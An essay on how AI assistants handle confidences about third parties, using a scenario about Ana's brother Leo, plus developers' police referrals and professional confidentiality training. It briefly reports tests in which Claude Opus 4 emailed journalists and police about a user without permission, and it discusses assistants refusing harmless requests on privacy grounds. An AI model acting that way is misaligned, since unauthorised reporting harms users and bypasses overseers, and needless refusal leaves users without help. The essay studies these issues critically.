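Suppose Ana writes, "Leo is drinking again and I'm so angry with him." An assistant trying to build rapport might answer, "After everything you've done for him! Do you think he's hiding anything else? How are things with his wife?" This sounds friendly, but it invites Ana to add to the record about Leo and to think worse of him. His marriage may have nothing to do with what she wanted to discuss.

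An assistant could also refuse by saying, "I'm sorry, but I can't discuss private information about other people." This protects almost nobody, even though it sounds responsible. The company already has the secret Ana typed, and refusing doesn't delete it. Refusing also leaves Ana without the help she wanted.

The best argument for refusing is that it might teach Ana to say less next time. But she may instead take the problem to a friend, who isn't obviously a safer listener. The people Salerno and Slepian surveyed had revealed about a quarter of the secrets confided to them. Ana might also talk to nobody, which wouldn't help her or Leo.

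OpenAI considers it a mistake for a model to refuse, on privacy grounds, to list estate agents in a Texas city or to extract names and phone numbers from an alumni directory that the user uploaded. A user asking how to support her brother has at least as good a claim to help as a user who wants those phone numbers.

In a private chat, refusing to discuss Leo is usually a worse error than joining in, because it certainly fails Ana and does little for Leo. Joining in is worse if the assistant has persistent memory, which keeps the extra details, or if Ana is about to act on her anger. Developers don't have to choose between the two errors, because an assistant's willingness to discuss Leo is separate from its curiosity about him. Making it less curious needn't make it less helpful.

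Before asking a question, the assistant can consider whether the answer would change its advice. It matters whether Leo wants to stop drinking, because Ana should approach him differently if he doesn't. His marriage could matter too if Ana is wondering whether to involve his wife, but the assistant doesn't need to ask about it if Ana only wants to know how to start a conversation with him.

### Whether discretion costs rapport

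Discretion and rapport conflict to some extent. Gossip creates a sense of intimacy because the listener feels chosen to hear it. Krueger and Osler suggest that a company could let a chatbot gossip to deepen users' attachment to it. If Ana is furious, she will probably enjoy hearing the assistant agree that Leo is selfish more than being asked what he said. A company that adjusts its models to immediate ratings would notice if she enjoyed the conversation less, but any trust gained through restraint might take months to show.

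But people who gossip also reveal how they treat people who aren't there. A user who hears an assistant speculate about Leo has some reason to wonder what it might say about her. Krueger and Osler imagine users of the companion app Replika discovering that the chatbot has gossiped about them, and expect those users to feel much as they would if a friend had done it. People who revealed secrets came across badly in the studies by Hart and colleagues, so visible discretion would probably earn an assistant some trust, though the studies don't show how much.

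An assistant can also be warm without saying anything about Leo. Telling Ana "It sounds exhausting to be the only one who knows" is kinder than joking at her brother's expense, and it neither reveals anything new about him nor invites her to. Directing sympathy at the person who is present removes most of the conflict.

However, Ana could mistake the assistant's good manners for a promise of confidentiality that its company hasn't made, and tell it more than she otherwise would. So the assistant shouldn't assure her that Leo's secret is safe. If she asks, it should explain what it knows about how conversations are stored and reviewed, and admit what it doesn't know.

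### Ana wants advice

Ana writes that Leo has started drinking again, that he asked her to tell no one, and that she doesn't know what to do. A good reply might be:

> That's a lot to carry on your own, especially when you've promised to keep it quiet. You could start by telling Leo you're glad he told you and asking what would help. It might help to talk when he's sober and neither of you is in a rush. You can care about him without checking up on him every day. Did he say whether he wants to stop, or did he mainly need someone to know?

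The assistant treats Ana's problem as a normal one and gives her something to do, without diagnosing Leo or guessing why he relapsed. It asks only whether he wants to quit, because the answer would change the advice. Someone who wants to quit may welcome help finding a support group, but someone who doesn't may stop confiding in Ana if she pushes.

The assistant also doesn't scold Ana for breaking her promise. She probably told it because she can't tell anyone else, and talking to an outsider might make it easier to keep the secret from the people Leo had in mind.

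### Ana wants to tell their mother

A week later Ana writes, "I think I should tell Mum." She may have a good reason. Perhaps their mother helped Leo stop last time, or Ana can't cope alone. The assistant doesn't know whether Leo asked for silence out of shame, or because their mother once made things worse. It could say:

> It makes sense to want your mum's help. Leo asked you to keep this to yourself, though, so it might go better if you speak to him first. You could tell him you can't manage this alone, and ask whether he'd tell her himself or let you do it. If you decide to talk to her anyway, I can help you work out what to say.

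When a user asks whether to break up with someone, OpenAI wants the model to help the user think and leave the decision to them. The suggested reply to Ana goes a little further by recommending that she speak to Leo first, because she can't take it back once she has told her mother. Since nobody is in danger, waiting a day to tell her does very little harm.

The assistant should raise Leo's request once. If Ana has thought about it and still wants to tell their mother, repeating the point would be lecturing her, and refusing to help would achieve little, since she can easily write the message herself. The assistant can do more for Leo by helping with the wording. Their mother needs to know that he is drinking again and what kind of support he might accept, but the message can leave out that his wife has moved out and what he said about his childhood.

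A vague message can be worse than either telling or keeping quiet. Suppose the assistant drafts a message for Ana to send to her and Leo's mother that says, "Leo's having a hard time, but I'd better let him explain." Their mother knows that he used to drink, so she will probably guess the reason and phone him that evening. Leo then learns that Ana said something, while their mother still doesn't know how to help. If Ana asks for a message like this, the assistant should warn her how their mother is likely to read it.

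### Their mother asks on a shared account

Suppose Ana shares an account with her mother, who types, "Is something wrong with Leo? Has Ana said anything?" Even a discreet answer like "I can't share that" suggests that there is something to share.

A small calculation shows how much this can reveal. Suppose their mother thinks there is a 30% chance that Ana has told the assistant something worrying about Leo. Suppose also that the assistant says "I can't share that" 90% of the time when it holds such a secret, and 5% of the time when it doesn't. After she reads the reply, the chance that there is a secret becomes

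(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89

She has gone from a vague worry to near certainty, although the assistant never mentioned drinking. A reply reveals nothing only if the assistant is equally likely to give it either way:

P(reply | secret) = P(reply | no secret)

Tests of discretion can miss what a refusal reveals. In *MEMARENA*, Zhang and Ma (2026) simulated 50 people over 15 days and gave each an assistant that remembered the conversations its owner had taken part in. Other people then asked the assistants for facts, including some they weren't allowed to have. In one illustration, Bob asks Charlie's assistant what Alice said about her medical appointment, and the model answer is "I cannot disclose that information." That keeps the details from Bob but suggests that Alice did discuss the appointment.

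A second model sorted the replies into five categories. When the person asking wasn't entitled to the fact, every category except correct disclosure counted as a success. The table illustrates the categories with invented replies to the mother's question.

| Category | A reply of this kind | Counts as a success? | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses correctly | "He's drinking again." | No | It reveals the secret |
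| Discloses wrongly | "He's had the flu." | Yes | It is false |
| Doesn't know | "I don't know of anything." | Yes | It is false if the assistant has the fact |
| Refuses | "I can't share that." | Yes | It suggests there is a secret |
| Other | "Shall we plan Sunday lunch?" | Yes | It ignores her question |

The scoring does stop a model from succeeding by refusing everything. The overall score is the harmonic mean of two rates:

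score = 2PU / (P + U)

P is the share of forbidden questions on which the assistant withholds the fact, and U is the share of permitted questions that it answers correctly. If an assistant always refuses, P is 1 and U is 0, so it scores zero. But an assistant that answers permitted questions and lies when asked forbidden ones could get a perfect score.

The results also show that a low leak rate can have little to do with discretion. Zhang and Ma tested five small open-weight models. When the models received the conversations containing the answer, they revealed the protected fact in 75% to 99% of the cases where they should have withheld it. Adding a label stating whether access was allowed hardly helped. With ordinary memory systems, the models leaked in at most 19% of cases, but the rate was low mostly because they couldn't find the fact. Only 0.6% of their non-leaking replies were refusals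 based on who was asking. Larger current assistants may do much better, but a tester should still check why an assistant didn't leak the fact.

OpenAI's rule for questions about confidential instructions would also suit the mother's question. The model should refuse rather than lie, and its refusal should neither confirm nor deny that anything is confidential. In OpenAI's example, a hidden instruction bans the word "delve" and a user asks whether the instructions include it. Both "yes" and "no" break the rule, while "Sorry, I can't help with that" follows it. The refusal protects the instruction only if the model gives the same answer about words that aren't in its instructions. If it denies any ban on "banana" but refuses to answer about "delve", the user can infer that "delve" is banned.

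For Leo's mother, the assistant could say:

> I don't pass on what people tell me about each other, and I'd give you the same answer if nobody had told me anything. If you're worried about Leo, you could ask him how he's been lately. I can help you think of a good way to start, if you like.

The reply is true as long as the assistant behaves this way. It has to give the same answer about everyone in the family, and it has to withhold good news as well as bad. If it told their mother last month that Leo was doing well, she could infer from today's refusal that something had changed. The policy must depend on the kind of question, never on the contents of the memory. The assistant can still say when Leo is arriving for lunch, but it should treat every question about how a relative is coping the same way. Its tone matters too, because suddenly sounding solemn about Leo would reveal that something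 was wrong.

If their mother presses and says, "So there is something," the assistant can reply that it would say the same to Leo if he asked about her. She may find this irritating, but it also assures her that the assistant won't repeat her own confidences, so discretion could build rapport here. Ideally the assistant would explain the policy when the family first shares the account, as a couple's counsellor explains a secrets policy before anyone phones.

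Many people would tell a white lie here, such as "He's fine, as far as I know." It would end the conversation and protect Leo better than any refusal, at least for now. But his mother might act on it, for instance by bringing him a bottle of wine on Sunday. If she later learned the truth, she would have no reason to believe the assistant the next time it said someone was fine. OpenAI allows a lie as a last resort to protect information that higher-level instructions have marked as confidential, but a promise between a brother and sister doesn't seem to qualify.

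Careful wording won't keep a confidence private if Ana's mother can scroll up and read what Ana wrote. A shared account is like the group chats that Ruzzetti and colleagues studied, except that the other person may read the messages later. Audience-labelled memory would help only if the system could tell who was typing. Separate accounts for Ana and her mother would be better protection. If the assistant learns that several people use one account, it should tell Ana that the account is shared the next time she raises something private, before she goes into detail.

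### An email drafted from Ana's files

Ana's aunt Rosa has invited the family for a weekend and wants to know how many beds to make up. Ana asks her assistant to reply using her messages and calendar. The assistant finds that Leo is coming with his two children. It also finds a message in which he tells Ana that he is drinking again, that his wife has moved out, and that he hasn't told the rest of the family.

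The drinking is easy to leave out, because Rosa doesn't need to know about it to make up beds. The assistant also shouldn't ask her to keep wine off the table, because that would hint at the drinking. If Ana wants to make that request, she can decide how to put it.

The separation is harder, because an accurate answer to Rosa's question implies it. She is expecting four adults: Ana, her mother, Leo and his wife. If the email asks for beds for three adults and two children, she will wonder who isn't coming. Ana may not have noticed this, since she is thinking about beds. Before sending anything, the assistant could tell her:

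> I've drafted a reply to Rosa asking for beds for three adults and two children. She'll probably notice that Leo's wife isn't coming, and his message says he hasn't told the family yet. Do you want to check with him first? I could thank Rosa now and say you'll confirm the numbers by Thursday.

Under OpenAI's test for sending private content to outsiders, Ana's request covers the number of beds, but she may not have authorized the conclusion Rosa will draw from it. Confirming the numbers later is truthful and gives Leo time to tell people himself. Inventing a reason for his wife's absence, such as a work trip, would protect him for one weekend, but he and Ana would then have to keep up the story.

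An assistant should raise a concern only when a draft would tell the recipient something that, judging by the files, the recipient doesn't know and the person it concerns wants to keep quiet. If it did so every time an email mentioned a relative, Ana would soon get annoyed and start approving drafts without reading the warnings. If it raises a concern and Ana answers that Leo phoned Rosa last night and told her everything, it should send the email without asking what he said.

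## When should an assistant or its developer warn someone outside the conversation?

Ana's assistant can leave Leo's separation out of an email because nobody is harmed if Rosa hears about it a week later. Silence is harder to defend when a chat suggests that somebody may be killed. Developers treat three possible responses very differently: the model could urge its user to act, the model could contact an outsider itself, or the company's staff could report the chat to the police.

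### Who can give a warning

Speaking to the user is the least controversial option. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to give safety information and suggest emergency help when the user or anyone else is in imminent danger. Anthropic's constitution has a similar rule that businesses building products on Claude can't switch off. Following either rule doesn't break a confidence, because the information stays with the person who supplied it.

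Both companies are much warier of letting a model contact outsiders. Under the Model Spec, a model may discourage a user who seems about to commit a crime but should generally not contact the authorities. Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle be right to report serious wrongdoing without permission. For now it tells Claude to rule this out, because Claude's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

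In May 2025 Anthropic reported that, in tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed journalists and the police about a user's apparent crimes when it had access to a computer and instructions to take initiative. Ordinary products now give models similar access. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "always-on" agents that have their own computers and work in whatever apps the user connects. The user sets rules for what a dot may do alone, and a separate check takes place before it acts. If such an agent called the police because of something it had read in Ana's messages, and not because she told it to, it would be making the decision itself instead of carrying out hers.

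The main reason to let a model decide is speed, since an attack could happen before an employee reads the chat. But a model usually can't check whether a threat is real, a joke or part of a novel. A malicious person could type a murder plan into somebody else's open account and send armed police to the owner's home. A flaw in one model's judgement would also recur in millions of conversations. For now the developers' restriction seems right, but it leaves the company's staff as the only people who can act when the user won't.

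OpenAI's staff make such reports. Google's long-standing policy on user data also lets the company inform a government agency when it reasonably believes it can prevent a death or serious physical harm. These policies let employees disclose information and leave them to decide how strong the evidence must be.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Lior (2026) recounts in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* that an 18-year-old killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

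O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned it but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral required at the time.

After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning offenders missed. OpenAI discovered the account after the shooting, once her name was public, and gave it to the police too.

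OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to discuss a target, a means and a time before staff can treat the risk as imminent and credible. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would make a referral if it discovered the same account today. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and regular reviews of the automated system's thresholds.

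O'Leary writes that work on the new criteria began "several months" before the letter, so it started before the shooting. She doesn't mention any review of accounts that had been banned under the old criteria. Such a review might have alerted the police to this account in time, and it would have covered far fewer people than a new search of everyone's chats.

Imminence was a poor test here. The attack came eight months later, so the reviewers may have been right in June that none was imminent. But a company that bans someone loses much of its chance to see what they do next. The English court in *Egdell* accepted that a doctor could disclose a distant danger when the chance to give a useful warning would soon pass. By the same reasoning, before banning a user for violent content, staff should ask whether anyone else will be watching that person once the account is closed.

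It is uncertain whether a referral would have saved anyone. British Columbia's premier suggested that OpenAI may have had a chance to prevent the shooting, but neither the company nor the authorities had published the chats when Lior wrote in April. The police might have found nothing they could act on, or questioned her and left, as the campus police did with Poddar before he killed Tatiana Tarasoff. But they would at least have had eight months to combine the chats with whatever else they knew.

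### From a flagged chat to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how a chat can now reach the police. Software scans what users write and do with classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, lists of banned terms and tools that recognize known files. When the software flags a conversation or an account, a trained employee reviews it in context, including surrounding messages and patterns over time. The employee can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.

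OpenAI then investigates a limited number of cases more deeply, rating the risk against structured criteria. If it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, it notifies the police. Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to appeal a referral to the police. Such an appeal would be hard to design, since warning the suspect could ruin the police investigation. Someone like Leo, who is mentioned in another person's chat, would have no account from which to appeal anyway.

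OpenAI sometimes contacts people other than the police. If reviewers see signs of acute distress in a teenager's conversations, a parent with a linked account can receive an alert containing only the information needed to keep the teenager safe. In the April document, the company also promised that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom it would notify if they might need support. Neither feature is designed to warn a potential victim. A man who threatens his wife is unlikely to name her as his contact, and if he names his sister, she would learn of the danger before his wife.

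OpenAI announced further measures on 30 October. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may suspend an account after several such chats (Reuters, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, 2026). Ending a chat stops the model from helping with a plan, but it also ends any attempt to talk the person down, and they may have nobody else to talk to. Ending the chat makes sense when someone keeps asking about weapons, but less sense when someone is frightened by their own thoughts.

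In the same announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or a little more than two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of arrests or charges. So we can't tell from the total whether OpenAI refers too many people or too few. More data may come in the first of its twice-yearly safety reports, due in early 2027 according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI says its work on recognizing warning signs reliably is unfinished (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026).

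### An arrest in Brazil

OpenAI linked to news reports about two cases as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. In one, police arrested a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Diniz (2026) reported for BBC News Brasil, in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, that police believed the messages he had exchanged with ChatGPT over about two months pointed to a plan to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and take his own life.

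According to a later BBC account, which appears in Ukrainian as InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), OpenAI alerted the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. A cybercrime unit in the justice ministry passed the information to the state police, who arrested the man three days later, on 19 June. The police hurried because they believed he meant to kill the boy by the 20th. They found four bottles of unidentified substances and a noose in his house.

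If the police were right about the date, the referral may have saved a child's life. But the man denies that he meant to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot. He spent 54 days in custody before a court released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy and the boy's mother. When the BBC account appeared in September, he faced no charges, and investigators were still checking whether he had approached a hired killer, as he told ChatGPT he had.

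OpenAI gave the police the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. According to Rijo, the defence lawyer objected to this. Maíra Fernandes, a criminal lawyer, similarly told the BBC that nobody can judge the messages without the whole conversation, which would show whether the chatbot had merely responded to the man or had steered him. OpenAI didn't explain to the BBC why it left out the replies.

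The objection is strong. The meaning of "I want to see him suffer" depends on whether the user confessed it unprompted or wrote it as an answer in a story that the model suggested. The experiments on warmth give another reason to include the model's replies, since a model that readily agrees with its user could encourage someone to say more extreme things. The replies might also count against the suspect, for instance if he kept describing a plan after the model urged him to get help. A disclosure should normally be limited to what is necessary, but here the police need the replies to interpret the threat.

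Asiae's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* describes a simpler case in Florida, in which a 25-year-old told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. His plan included places she often went. He received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring. Asiae dates the conversation to March, while according to the BBC, OpenAI reported him in August. If both dates are right, OpenAI reported him long after the deadline he had set.

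Successes like these are worth having, but a company will naturally publicize its best cases. They reveal little about the other referrals.

### How many flags would be right?

Even a very accurate detector will mostly flag harmless people if real threats are rare enough. O'Leary put the number of ChatGPT users in the hundreds of millions. The other numbers below are invented because OpenAI has not published its error rates.

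Suppose that 500 million people use an assistant over three months, and that one in a million is planning serious violence and reveals it in a chat. That makes 500 dangerous users. Suppose also that the software flags 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else:

correct flags = 0.9 × 500 = 450

false flags = 0.001 × 499,999,500 ≈ 500,000

share correct = 450 / (450 + 500,000) ≈ 0.09%

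The detector wrongly flags one harmless user in a thousand, but only about one in 1,100 of its flags is correct. A company that sent every flag straight to the police would report half a million innocent people each quarter.

Human review changes the result a lot. Suppose an employee keeps 80% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, and a deeper investigation then keeps the same percentages of the remaining flags.

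| Stage | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the account | 450 | 500,000 | 0.09% |
| Employee passes it on | 360 | 5,000 | 6.7% |
| Investigation leads to a referral | 288 | 50 | 85% |

The employees would have to read about 5,400 flagged accounts a day. At five minutes each, that would take around 57 people working eight-hour shifts, which a large company could easily afford. Reviewers who had to read months of messages would need far longer.

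The 85% figure is probably too high. It depends on the investigators' mistakes being unrelated to the employees' mistakes, but both groups are likely to find the same cases confusing. A harmless user whom both the software and an employee mistook for dangerous will probably look dangerous to an investigator too. If the investigation let through 10% of the remaining false flags instead of 1%, there would be 500 mistaken referrals, and only 37% of all referrals would be correct. The share would also fall to 37% if the investigators did as well as in the table but only one user in ten million was dangerous.

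Caution also means missing some dangerous users. In the table, 212 of the 500 are never reported to the police because the software misses 50, the employees dismiss 90 and the investigators dismiss 72. Looser criteria like those OpenAI adopted would catch some of them but would also lead to more referrals of harmless people. Which error is worse depends on what the police do next. A mistaken referral that leads to a polite visit may be worth risking to prevent a murder, but 54 days in a cell is a serious harm if the man had no plan.

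Nobody can fill in such a table exactly. If the police stop someone before an attack, they may never learn whether that person would have carried it out. A developer could still publish how many accounts its software flagged, how many a person read, how many it referred and what the police found. Outsiders would learn far more from that than from the total of 200.

False flags in the harmless column also intrude on people's privacy before any referral. In this example, employees read half a million people's chats because of false flags, and many of those chats will describe relatives and friends. Ana's messages about Leo could be among them.

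### Should the law require developers to warn?

Long-standing privacy laws in the United States and Canada permit some emergency disclosures but do not require them. American law lets a communications provider give the authorities the contents of messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure. How far that statute covers chatbots is unsettled. Canada's private-sector privacy law lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security.

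Lior argues for going further and adapting the *Tarasoff* duty to AI companies. By her count, 29 American states require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 permit it, and four have no such rule. She thinks a narrow version of the duty could apply to developers, though courts would have to work out its limits case by case.

Knowing about a threat is one ground for a duty to act, and being able to do something about it is another. Once software has flagged a threat and staff have reviewed it, the company is no longer a passive carrier of messages. It may have a fuller record than a therapist who sees a patient for an hour a week. It can also act on the threat, for example by restricting the account, calling the police or alerting an emergency contact. Patricia Peck, a Brazilian specialist in digital law interviewed by the BBC, thinks an ethical and sometimes legal duty arises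 once a conversation points to a specific victim, available means and an immediate risk.

Lior adds that a duty to warn would conflict less with a developer's other obligations than with a therapist's, because developers promise less secrecy. This removes one obstacle to a duty but is not a reason to have one. If weak promises were enough to justify disclosure, they would also justify telling Leo's employer about his drinking. A company that trains its assistant to sound like a confidant should also not benefit from having promised little secrecy in the small print.

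A claim that a company failed to act on a known threat also has a practical advantage, because it is an ordinary negligence claim. The court can examine what the staff knew and did without having to decide whether a language model is a defective product or how it produced a particular sentence.

*Tarasoff* rested on the special relationship that treatment creates, and a developer has no such relationship with its users. Unlike an employee who reviews a chat, a therapist has usually met the patient, can ask follow-up questions, and can respond to a threat by changing the treatment or arranging a hospital bed. Even clinicians predict violence only moderately well, so Lior doubts that moderators have the expertise that a broad duty to warn would require.

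A reporting duty would also lead some users to say less. Justice Clark made this argument about patients. It is weaker for chatbots in one way, because nobody has shown that talking to one prevents violence, as treatment can. But the duty could deter relatives who want advice about a dangerous person. If Ana believes that mentioning her brother's threat will send the police to him, she may not mention it, and the assistant will have no chance to persuade her to warn the victim. Someone planning an attack can avoid being reported by running an open-weight model at home, where no company sees the conversation.

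The most serious objection is that if companies can be sued for missing a threat, they have a reason to read more chats and report more people. *Tarasoff* affects a therapist with a few dozen patients, but a similar rule for a large developer could affect the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warned in The New York Times' *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) that more reports could overwhelm the police. Police have little use for reports that aren't "timely, relevant and actionable."

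A duty could even weaken prosecutions. The US Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches applies to the government, so private companies are generally free to inspect what is on their own systems. If the law made them search, a court might treat them as agents of the government and exclude the evidence they found. Another person interviewed by The New York Times feared that a duty could turn companies' current checks into unconstitutional searches.

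A duty to warn could follow the model of American law on images of child sexual abuse, which requires providers to report such images when they become aware of them but doesn't oblige them to search. A similar rule for threats would apply only once a company's own reviewers had concluded that a user posed a serious danger. The comparison is imperfect because software can match a known illegal image, while recognizing a threat takes judgement. Companies might also stop monitoring to avoid learning anything that would trigger the duty. Lior recognizes this danger, though she expects courts to reject deliberate blindness.

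The strongest case is for a narrow legal duty to act. If trained staff have concluded that a user is likely to kill an identifiable person, it is hard to see why the law should let them close the account and tell nobody. The law should give staff some choice in how to respond, and protect them if they honestly make a report that proves mistaken or honestly decide not to report.

However, such a duty might not have applied to Tumbler Ridge, which has done most to prompt calls for one. OpenAI's reviewers concluded that the account did not meet the threshold, and it isn't publicly known whether the chats pointed to any particular victim. To cover that case, the law would have to hold companies liable for dangers that their staff should have recognized. *Tarasoff* made therapists liable in this way, and Justice Mosk objected that no reliable standard existed for judging them. There is even less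 of a standard for people who review chats.

### Ana reports that Leo has threatened his wife

Suppose Leo's wife tells him she isn't coming back. The next morning, Ana writes to her assistant that Leo called late at night, drunk, and said he was going to kill his wife for leaving. He knows where his wife is staying. Ana can't tell whether he meant it, and he made her promise not to repeat it.

The danger comes from Leo, who isn't the user, and the assistant has only Ana's word for what he said. OpenAI's procedure wasn't written for this situation. Its reviewers consider whether "a user may carry out an act of violence", which would exclude Leo. But the condition for a referral is that a conversation indicates a risk of harm to others, which could include a risk from him. Software might also flag Ana, since quoting a death threat takes much the same words as making one.

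The assistant should first help Ana get a warning to the people who can act. A good reply might be:

> That must have been frightening to hear. If Leo could be on his way to her, or you think she's in danger right now, call the emergency number and tell them what he said and where she is. If not, please ring her this morning so she can decide how to keep herself and the children safe. I know you promised, but this is too serious to keep quiet. Do you know where he is, and whether he has a gun? I can't contact anyone from here, but I can help you work out what to say.

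The reply starts with the emergency call because Ana might stop reading after a sentence or two. The answers to both questions could change the advice. Police and domestic-violence services take a threat to kill especially seriously when the couple has just separated or the person making the threat has a weapon. The assistant shouldn't ask why the marriage ended, because that doesn't matter this morning.

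This is good advice whether or not Leo meant what he said. If he did, his wife gains time to protect herself. If he didn't, she has been badly frightened and his sister has shared something he told her in confidence, but these harms are small compared with a death. The assistant therefore doesn't have to decide how dangerous Leo is. A company considering sending the police to him would have to decide that, and it would know much less than Ana, who heard his voice, knows what he is like when drunk, and may know whether he has hurt his wife before.

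Ana is also freer to act than many professionals. A Texas psychiatrist who heard the threat from Leo could tell the police but not his wife, while Ana can tell both. Ana should repeat the threat to his wife as closely as possible in his own words, and tell her when he called and that he knows where she is. If Ana said only "Leo's in a bad way, so be careful," his wife wouldn't know what he had threatened. His wife doesn't need to hear about his support group or anything else he has confided to Ana.

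The assistant can help with the next steps too. Ana can write down what Leo said while she remembers it and keep any messages he sent. If Leo might have access to his wife's phone, a call is safer than a text. A domestic-violence helpline can advise Ana as well as Leo's wife, and help with a plan for the children. Ana shouldn't confront Leo alone or tell him that she has warned anyone. An agent that can make calls could ring the police for her, but only if she tells it to.

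Ana may refuse, perhaps replying that Leo says terrible things when he drinks and would never hurt anyone. When she wanted to tell their mother about the drinking, the assistant did best to raise Leo's request once and then leave the decision to her. Now that a life is at stake, it should try again and look for a step she finds easier, such as calling a helpline without giving Leo's name. It can point out that his wife could be hurt if Ana is wrong about him. It shouldn't threaten to report Leo, since it can't, and it shouldn't promise that nobody at the company will.

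The company should contact the police only as a last resort, when the threat is specific and Ana seems unlikely to act in time. Its report should make clear that Ana is a witness and that the threat is second-hand, and it should include the assistant's replies. Contacting the police could also put Ana at risk. Leo told only his sister, so if the police arrive he will know who repeated the threat. If Ana calls them herself, she can prepare first, for example by arranging to stay with a friend, but if the company calls without telling her, she may first hear about it from Leo.

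The company might also hold evidence that Ana has never seen, because Leo may use the same assistant. A search of his account could show that he has been asking how to find his wife's new address, or how to apologize to her. But if an accusation were enough to justify a search, anyone could have a former partner's chats searched by making up a threat. Staff should need more than Ana's word before they look, unless the danger is so immediate that they would already be calling the police.

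## How is discretion trained and audited, in the professions and in assistants?

A rule about when a company's staff may open Leo's chats protects him only if they follow it. Similarly, thousands of hospital employees can open records they have no reason to read. To prevent this, hospitals teach confidentiality and check who opened which records. There is much better evidence that checking changes behaviour than that teaching does.

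### What the professions teach

Most trainees first learn about confidentiality in an ethics course, which covers the code, the law and the exceptions. *Health professionals' knowledge and attitude towards patient confidentiality and associated factors* linked training in medical ethics to what professionals knew about confidentiality and how they felt about it. But it surveyed them only once, so the link may exist because people who already cared about the subject were more likely to take the training.

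*Practices in security and confidentiality of HIV/AIDS patients' information*, a national survey of clinic staff in Vietnam, comes closer to measuring behaviour. Staff with better knowledge and attitudes had better security practices. They also appeared to protect patients' personal health information better, but those differences were not statistically significant.

Some staff get very little training in confidentiality. In *Barriers and facilitators to maintaining confidentiality for HIV and AIDS patients*, a study of care in South Africa's Eastern Cape, one participant was last trained in 2015. Another had attended only a course on medication guidelines, with "nothing on confidentiality". *A conceptual framework for developing a boundary-based confidentiality training programme* proposes a course for nurses in this field. It makes the plausible assumption that nurses who understand confidentiality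 better are more likely to keep it, but this is also what most needs testing.

Trainees practise applying the rules to case vignettes. A trainee counsellor might read that Ana's mother has phoned to ask whether Ana is a client, and have to find a reply that neither confirms nor denies it. This tests whether the trainee recognizes the problem, but the trainee has time to think and doesn't have to deal with a distressed caller. GPT-4 handled privacy much better when answering yes/no questions than when writing messages, and people may have the same gap between knowing and doing.

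Role-play restores some of the pressure of a real consultation. *Teen Actors Teaching Communication Skills* describes a programme in which high school students played patients for trainee paediatricians. The trainees had to handle "conditional confidentiality", offering a teenager privacy while explaining when the doctor would have to tell someone. Earlier studies of this kind of training found improvements in knowledge, comfort and clinical skills, and trainees who received structured feedback had better interview skills in the long term. *‘Demystifying’ the encounter with adolescent patients* also reports that practice with simulated teenagers improves interviewing and counselling.

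These are changes in behaviour, at least in front of an actor, and they suggest that a doctor can learn to explain the limits of confidentiality well. A test with a simulated patient can't show whether the same doctor keeps quiet about real patients at dinner.

Licensing examinations set a minimum standard of knowledge, and supervised practice lets an experienced colleague see how a trainee applies it. Their effect on discretion is hard to study because nearly everyone who practises has been through both. An examination probably wouldn't have screened out the American psychologists who admitted letting confidential information slip, since most of them knew it was wrong.

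Supervision should do more, especially if the supervisor listens to recordings. A trainee who describes a session from memory can leave out a mistake without noticing it. But a recording covers only the session, and most indiscreet talk happens afterwards.

### An email on the same day

The best evidence on behaviour comes from *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022), a trial at a large academic medical center. In the first seven months of 2018, the hospital's software flagged 444 employees for opening records they had no permission to view, of patients they weren't treating. The hospital emailed 219 of them the night they were flagged, saying that it had identified the access and that it was a privacy violation. It sent nothing to the other 225, and it disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

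Being noticed was apparently enough to deter employees from doing it again. Only four of those who got the email (2%) did so during the trial, compared with 90 of those who got no email (40%).

Jiang and colleagues call the trial nonrandomized but also write that the hospital selected the recipients randomly. Their description of the statistics refers to hospitals' Medicaid costs, which looks like text left over from another paper. One of the researchers worked at Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to records. None of this easily explains a gap between 2% and 40%.

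A bigger limitation is that the trial can't show whether the email deterred employees from opening other patients' records, because even those who got no email rarely did so. Of their 326 repeat breaches, 313 involved the same patient as before. The email did stop employees from returning to the same patient's record.

### Checking who opened a record

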